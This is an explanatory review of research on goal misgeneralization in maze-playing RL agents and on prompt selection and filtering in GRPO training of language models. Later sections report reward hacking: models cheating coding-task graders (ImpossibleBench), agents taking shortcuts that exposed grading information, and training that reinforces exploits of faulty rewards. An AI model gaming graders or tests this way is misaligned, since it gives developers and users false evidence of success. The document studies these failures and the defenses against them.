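The tests so far measure whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar levels. An agent can cope well and still pursue the wrong goal, for instance by crossing a new maze without a wrong turn but ending up where the developer never wanted it to go. In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent on new levels but pursues a proxy, a different goal that happened to match the intended one during training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish it from capability misgeneralization, where the agent is incompetent in the new setting. They warn that improving an agent's abilities can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. A success rate doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization,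 since both count as failures.

A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, so this differs from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, where the developer gives the system an imperfect proxy as its goal.

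More varied levels fixed the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels was enough for Langosco and colleagues' agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) varied the coin's position within only the last fifth of each level, and the agent then collected coins wherever they were placed. But a developer can make such a change only after noticing what the agent might confuse with the goal. A teacher that finds levels exposing this confusion by itself would be more useful.

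### Levels that separate the goal from the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., July 2025) studies whether choosing levels by regret can find the ones that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. In its main example, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. On most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behavior.

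A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the maximum true reward by more than a constant C. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, but one with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because a mouse can maximize the proxy reward by going to the corner and sitting there until time runs out. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β after deployment.

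Suppose α is 1%, every maze is solvable, and speed doesn't matter. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner (99%) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads for the cheese but gets lost 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

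Training for average return favors the corner policy over the slightly clumsy policy that pursues the intended goal. It also gives little incentive to move from the corner policy to the perfect one, since the gain is only 0.01. In a batch of 256 random mazes, only two or three would give the mouse evidence that reaching the corner isn't the intended goal.

A regret-maximizing teacher, by contrast, should show the corner policy only mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner, because the policy's regret is 1 in those mazes and 0 in the others. The policy's training return then drops from 0.99 to 0, so changing the policy can now raise its return by much more.

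### The two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn both halves of this argument into theorems. They assume that training gets within some small distance ε of the best possible score, since no real training run is perfect. Write V for the average true return and Λ for a distribution of levels. For average return, they assume that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is then a policy π that is optimal for the proxy after deployment and satisfies both

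$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \qquad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

With α = ε = 1%, the corner policy is such a policy. The theorem shows only that it counts as good enough. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily. More accurate training would also rule it out, because a policy within ε of the best average return can lose at most ε/α, on average, on the distinguishing training levels. At α = 1%, getting within 0.001 of the best average would limit that loss to 0.1.

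The other theorem concerns minimax regret. Suppose a policy's largest regret, over all distributions of levels, is within ε of the smallest achievable. Then, whatever the proxy and whatever α is,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. One policy could therefore, in principle, act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one after deployment. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so the guarantee limits regret from incompetence as well as from pursuing the wrong goal. Conversely, a policy whose return is within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

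### How far the assumptions hold

The agent sees the whole level in these experiments, unlike most of the earlier maze agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to agents with a partial view by adding a term for regret that no policy can remove, but this term can make the guarantee useless. If the level space also contained the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, where regret can't fall below 1, the guarantee would hold even for a mouse that never goes to the cheese.

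The theorem also assumes a teacher that always finds the distribution with the highest regret. If the teacher falls short of that regret by δ, the bound on the loss grows from ε to ε + δ. Against the corner policy, a replay teacher whose buffer holds no distinguishing levels falls short by 1, the maximum return.

Finally, the level space must include the deployment levels, and the reward must be correct on them. The first requirement is a real restriction for anyone who can't simulate the situations that matter.

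### Three environments with a tempting proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13 × 13 grid, each with one generator for distinguishing levels and another for the rest. They mixed the two, varying the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained with α at 0% and 100% as baselines. They drew every test level from the distinguishing generator.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is going to the top-left corner.
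- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is going to a dish that usually holds the cheese. Reaching either object ends the episode. The agent's input marks the dish in six separate layers and the cheese in only one, which makes the dish easier to notice.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so grabbing every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

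They compared DR with robust PLR and ACCEL. ACCEL's edits changed walls and positions but never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each teacher used one of two regret estimates. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has had on that level, much as MaxMC does. The exact estimate replaces that highest return with the best possible return, which a program calculates from the maze. For Keys and Chests, this means checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

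The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before DR taught the intended goal.

| Environment | Runs per setting | Training steps | Share DR needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | 200 million | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | 200 million | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | 400 million | 10% |

Below these shares, the DR agents kept their skills and still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they used those skills to pursue the proxy goal, going to the corner or the dish, or carrying too many keys.

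The regret-based teachers usually did better. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them taught the intended goal at α = 1%, and some did so at lower values of α. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three environments at every α above zero. Robust PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust of the four combinations.

The levels that the teachers chose fit the explanation. In every case but one, the teachers chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have. But as α fell, they chose fewer, and every method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually failed. At α = 0.001%, DR trains on about 16 distinguishing mazes in a run of 200 million steps. Robust PLR generates about 31, because it also scores mazes that it doesn't train on, but it has to find and keep them among three million others.

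When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, even some good agents failed at particular positions, though this test used only one training run per setting.

Some test levels were unsolvable, so even a perfect agent wouldn't have had a perfect score. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of levels from the distinguishing generator and 18% of those from the other. The return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels is therefore the highest we can expect. The regret-based teachers quickly dropped unsolvable mazes from their buffers. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the same teachers select levels for low return instead of regret, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the buffer at most values of α, and the agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

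DR trained for the same number of steps as the other methods, but they simulated about three times as many steps in total and took about twice as long. Training DR for longer doesn't seem to close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, it gradually learned the intended goal at α = 0.1%, but at lower values of α it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

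### Why one estimate failed in Keys and Chests

The exception was the practical estimate in Keys and Chests. There, the teachers failed to favor distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than DR.

A distinguishing level has only three chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. Suppose the most chests it has opened on such a level is one, and its average is also one. The estimated regret is then 0, although the true regret is about 2. Suppose that on an ordinary level the most it has opened is three, and its average is 2.5. The estimated regret there is 0.5, so the teacher replays the ordinary level. ACCEL then fills the buffer with edited copies of that level, which may be why ACCEL, the more flexible method, suffered more.

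ACCEL did well in the same environment when it used exact regret, so the objective itself wasn't the problem. The estimates that Rutherford and colleagues criticized in robot navigation have a related weakness. Learnability may not solve it either. If a mouse always goes to the corner and never meets the cheese on the way, its success rate is 0, so the level's learnability is 0 even though its regret is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in this context.

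### Where do the distinguishing levels come from?

At α = 0, replay alone can't help, but ACCEL could still teach the intended goal if its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. If the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, no teacher can reveal the mistake.

The generator doesn't always have to cover every case for the agent to learn the intended goal. In another experiment, distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, while the tests placed it anywhere. DR did badly at every region size, but agents trained with the regret-based methods sometimes learned to go to the cheese.

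The danger of a proxy also depends on how the agent sees the level, and is greatest when the proxy is easier to perceive than the goal. When the input marked the dish in one layer instead of six, all methods, including DR, were fairly robust even at small α. Adding layers made DR much worse but barely changed which levels the teachers chose.

An incorrect reward is harder to deal with. Suppose a bug gives the mouse a reward of 10 for bumping into a certain wall in one maze out of 1,000. DR would rarely show the agent that maze. A regret-maximizing teacher would replay it, because an agent that ignores the bug has high regret there, and this would train the agent to exploit the bug. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests applying minimax regret to the reward as well. The developer would treat the strength of the correlation between the stated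 reward and the true one as unknown, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across the possible strengths. The paper mentions PLR as one way to do this but leaves it to future work.

### Related experiments in 2026

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) offers evidence about how agents acquire proxies, though it doesn't repeat the comparison between DR and regret-based teachers. It trains an agent in a similar grid world, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed firmly for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Even with plenty of distinguishing levels, the agent went through a stage that looks like the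 proxy, so stopping training early could leave it at that stage. The paper's theory predicts this order, in which simple policies with high regret give way to more complex ones with low regret.

A proxy learned early may also be hard to remove. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color, and they kept some preference for the first object's features even when the second didn't share them. If such preferences also persist when the goal stays fixed, a teacher that finds distinguishing levels only late in training would have to overcome a preference the agent already has. Brown and Young changed the rewarded object between stages and didn't use an adaptive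 teacher, so their experiments don't test this directly.

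## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers also train language models on large collections of tasks, many of which are too easy or too hard to teach the model anything. Typically, the model writes an answer to a question, called a prompt, and a program called a verifier awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each prompt corresponds to a level, and p is again the model's success rate on it.

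### Scoring answers against one another

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It has no value network. Instead, the model answers each prompt several times, and the advantage of answer i depends on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

G is the number of answers in the group. If one of eight answers is correct, the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient.

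*Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the exact probability of such a uniform group:

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table shows this probability for several success rates and group sizes.

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |
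| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some versions of GRPO penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior, so a uniform group can still change it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 math problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems, the penalty dominated the update.

### More attempts help with hard prompts only

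A model that solves a prompt 2% of the time will usually produce at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. On an impossible prompt, extra attempts only use more compute. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) found that larger groups of attempts were less often uniform.

But several small groups can provide as many attempts as one large group. Eight groups of eight have the same 27% chance of containing no correct answer as one group of 64, if the model doesn't change between groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) varied the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of answers per batch fixed, and the learning curves hardly changed.

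A developer can't easily tell very hard prompts from impossible ones. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) looked at 218 math prompts that an earlier selection rule had removed because they earned no reward in training. Given 128 attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. Some of the other 102 may be solvable too, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a prompt on each attempt would fail all 128 about 28% of the time.

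Labels based on a few attempts are also unstable. Chakma and colleagues classed prompts as hard if the model solved them in at most 10% of attempts. With 8 to 16 attempts per prompt, the sets of hard prompts from two evaluations had an overlap of only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical sets. They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts per prompt.

### Discarding uniform groups

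The best-known response is dynamic sampling, which Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues introduced in *DAPO* (2025). It samples a group of answers for each prompt, discards any group whose answers all get the same reward, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks during training as the model masters more prompts.

The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. They added their improvements to GRPO one at a time, ending with dynamic sampling, which raised the score from 42% to 50%. They report that dynamic sampling barely affected total training time, because the longest answers determine how long each step takes and the model needed fewer steps.

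Other researchers have found dynamic sampling slower or less useful. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, about 16% of groups were uniform. Dynamic sampling slightly improved the results but made each pass through the data take about 40% longer, so the researchers went back to ordinary GRPO. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 70.6% on four benchmarks with resampling and 71.2% without it.

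An option that takes less compute is to drop uniform groups without replacing them. This keeps the direction of the reward gradient the same, but makes the gradient larger if the program averages over the remaining groups.

### Choosing prompts by learnability

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) treats each question as a level and applies the learnability score p(1 − p). Its method is close to Sampling for Learnability (SFL), but selects new questions at every training step.

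1. The program draws four times as many questions as it needs.
2. The model answers each question eight times.
3. The program keeps the quarter of the questions with the highest learnability.
4. The model trains on these, reusing the answers it has already written where possible.

They tested it with three learning algorithms. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates values by sampling many continuations of a partial answer. The last column shows how many times fewer steps the model needed to match the best score of ordinary training.

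| Algorithm | Training questions | Ordinary accuracy | With learnability | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed problems) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

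The method saves training steps, but with PPO and GRPO it generates about four times as many answers per step. The GRPO model therefore needed about 2.7 times as many answers as ordinary training to reach the same score. On MATH, PPO with the method still took about half as long as ordinary PPO, because generating answers was much faster than updating the model. VinePPO already generates so many answers that the selection step added only about 3% to its training time.

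Learnable questions also became harder to find as training progressed. On GSM8K with VinePPO, the researchers had to draw eight times as many questions as they needed. When they applied the method to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, they still found many learnable questions, but training on them barely improved the model.

### Predicting difficulty before generating answers

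Several methods avoid this extra computation by estimating success rates in advance. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) reviews many of them. GRESO skips prompts based on their past rewards. KGPS assumes that success rates drift, so its estimates become more uncertain as the model changes. This addresses the same problem as the staleness term in prioritized level replay (PLR). *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead trains an estimator alongside the model and keeps prompts with intermediate predicted success rates.

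*Prompt replay* (2026) is closer to PLR itself. It reuses prompts that gave a strong signal and mixes them with fresh ones. It stores only the prompts, so the current model writes new answers each time.

### Does filtering raise final performance?

The strongest recent test is *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), which reports 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each method had the same budget of generated tokens (the word fragments that make up an answer), and tokens in discarded answers counted toward it.

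The selection method draws 24 prompts and predicts the model's success on each from its internal activity after reading the prompt. The model then trains on the six prompts whose predictions are closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. On the main set of math problems, this raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for another. The other four models showed no significant gain. Choosing eight of the same 24 prompts at random did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the improvement came from the selection. Dynamic sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, because the groups it discarded used up part of the budget.

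The selection method mainly sped up training. The two models that benefited reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 22% fewer tokens and about 14% less training time. When Singh and colleagues doubled the training budget for one of them, the method's lead over ordinary GRPO shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, which was not significant. Ordinary GRPO with twice the learning rate also matched the selection method on that model. On the other model, ordinary GRPO came within half a point when its learning rate started twice as high and then fell to zero.

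With the default learning rate, selection raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them, and the number of mixed groups didn't predict which ones. Accuracy usually rose where the model was likely to fail most of the candidate prompts, so choosing prompts with a success rate near 50% meant choosing easier ones. The gains disappeared when the researchers aimed for a 25% success rate instead. The legged robots in the earlier benchmark also benefited from easier training levels.

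Two other studies support the view that filtering mostly saves compute. One of them, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model. In separate tests, dropping uniform groups and permanently removing prompts with a success rate of at least 90% each raised the estimated final performance. But the researchers also combined their best choices and reversed them one at a time in much longer runs. Most of these versions reached a similar level of performance and differed mainly in efficiency.

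In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO training on 100 synthetic counting problems with training on the 73 that remained after removing those the original model had either always or never solved in eight attempts. The model scored 77.8% on test problems after training on the 73 and 78.8% after training on all 100, a difference well within the noise. Both runs used the same number of answers, so including the other 27 problems left fewer answers for the 73, but this did not detectably lower the score.

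The larger gains in *DAPO* and *LILO* are harder to interpret because those studies compared methods mainly by training steps. However, Singh and Chaudhry used small models and short training runs, so filtering could still matter more for large models.

### Getting a signal from uniform groups

Some methods try to learn from uniform groups instead of discarding them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) adds a statistical prior, so that a group with no correct answers no longer counts as proof of a zero success rate. This made the gradients about 50% larger and improved test results. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which bases advantages on how uncertain the model was about each token.

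These methods can't reveal a correct answer that the model hasn't found. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains models to judge descriptions of emotions, adds the known correct answer to a group of the model's answers when all of them are wrong. The correct answer gets a positive advantage and the wrong ones get negative advantages. This makes the update partly supervised learning, and it requires an answer that the model can usefully imitate. The final number in a hard math problem, for example, doesn't show the model how to solve it.

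*QuestA* (2025) gives the model part of a solution as a hint. Suppose a model finds the first half of a solution in 2% of attempts and then completes it 10% of the time. Its success rate is 0.2%, so about 98% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. If the prompt includes the first half, the share of groups with no correct answer falls to about 43%. The researchers found that training with hints also improved performance on hard questions outside the training set.

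### Broken tasks for agents

Impossible tasks are a bigger problem when a language model acts as an agent, for example by using a website or editing code, because the task then depends on software that may not work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 simulated websites with tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Some pages had no working link to them, and some tasks required a button that didn't exist. Checking and repairing the sites raised the feasible share to 94.8%, and agents trained on the repaired sites performed better.

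*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found its generated tasks more reliable, with only 8 invalid in a sample of 144. Its generator wrote tasks for existing environments, whereas Zhang and colleagues generated the websites as well.

Developers can also check tasks before training. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) accepts a task only if a reference solution passes the task's own tests. This serves the same purpose as the breadth-first search for mazes. A task can pass this check and still be unfair if its tests require something the instructions don't mention. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds a second check for coding tasks, in which a judge inspects a solver's attempts and decides whether the task is worth training on.

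A solvable task can still give a false signal if the software sometimes crashes. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed and the eighth fails only because of a crash. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, so the update discourages actions that may have been good. Dynamic sampling would keep this group because its rewards are mixed. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes crashed attempts from the update but keeps those that the agent itself failed to finish.

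### When a faulty grader rewards cheating

An impossible task can also teach the wrong behavior if its grader has a flaw. Suppose no legitimate solution can pass the tests, but one attempt in a group of eight passes by exploiting them. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the update reinforces the exploit. Dynamic sampling keeps the group, and a method that selects by learnability favors the task more as the exploit's success rate approaches 50%. Similarly, a regret-maximizing teacher would replay the previous section's maze with the faulty reward.

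Language models do exploit graders in this situation. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks to make them impossible and measured how often models cheated to pass the tests. They cheated more often on tasks that had been easy in their original form. The benchmark evaluated existing models, so its results don't show how much of the cheating came from training on impossible tasks.

Du and colleagues saw agents take shortcuts that exposed grading information. The researchers' defenses include restricting network access and hiding the code's revision history while the agent works.

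Singh and colleagues observed a milder effect of a lenient verifier. Their standard verifier accepted the last number in an answer if the model hadn't put its result in a box, and models gradually stopped using the box during training. A stricter verifier prevented this without lowering accuracy.

### Choosing among 200 environments

Even if every task works, adding more kinds of task may not help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues studied agents that receive images as well as text. They collected 200 environments, each of which can produce many levels. With a fixed compute budget, adding environments did not steadily improve the agent.

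Part of the problem was interference between environments. Agents trained separately on each environment averaged 48.4, while one agent trained on a mixture averaged 43.2. When the researchers replaced the images with text, the averages were 70.4 and 69.5, respectively. The tasks were the same, so the images seem to account for most of the drop from mixed training. Gradients from different environments also conflicted more when the agent had to use images.

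To choose a better mixture, Zhu and colleagues used recorded attempts to identify the abilities that each environment requires. Their method then adds one environment at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda_1\,\text{new abilities} - \lambda_2\,\text{similarity} - \lambda_3\,\text{gradient conflict}$$

The weights λ balance the three terms. The method stopped after 30 environments, which covered all 72 core abilities. The table shows results on held-out environments for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Single-turn scores are success rates in per cent, and multi-turn scores are normalized returns.

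| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| 30 selected, with a curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

The random selection, spread evenly over categories, shows that using fewer environments isn't enough by itself. Without the penalty for gradient conflict, the smaller model's scores fell from 21.0 to 18.5 and from 12.2 to 6.8. This is stronger evidence that conflict matters than most earlier studies provide, although removing the penalty also changed which environments the method selected. Training on all 200 environments might work better with more compute, since Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training.

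The curriculum in the last row starts with small levels and supplements the image with text hints that describe it and explain the rules. The levels grow larger as the agent succeeds. Once it can handle the target size, the program removes some of the hints and returns to small levels. Before any training, a text description of the current state raised the smaller model's average single-turn success rate from 13.5% to 31.7%, so hints give the agent many more rewards to learn from.

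### Where the comparison with mazes breaks down

GRPO gets no learning signal from prompts that a model always or never solves, and the maze agent has the same problem with mazes. But a language model has already learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning starts, so it often has much less trouble getting a first reward than an untrained maze agent. Before GRPO, Chaudhry's model solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems when given 64 attempts at each. GRPO made the model more reliable, but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve at least once.

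Because GRPO estimates the success rate directly from a group of answers, it also avoids the value-network errors that can mislead PLR and ACCEL.

But language models usually train on a fixed set of prompts, whereas nearly every random maze is new. A program can predict a prompt's difficulty from its history, but the model may memorize the answers. In Foster and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. Reusing a buffer of learnable questions, as SFL does with levels, caused severe overfitting. New prompts are also harder to produce than new mazes, since changing a number in a math problem usually changes the answer that the verifier checks against.

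The two fields also test generalization differently. Singh and colleagues found that their gains carried over to 1,543 unseen MATH problems and to GSM8K, which they hadn't used for training. Zhu and colleagues' agents improved on held-out environments but barely changed on general image benchmarks. Both groups report average scores, whereas much of the research on environment design measures performance on unusual layouts or on an agent's worst levels. A prompt filter could leave average accuracy unchanged and still make a model better or worse on rare, difficult problems.
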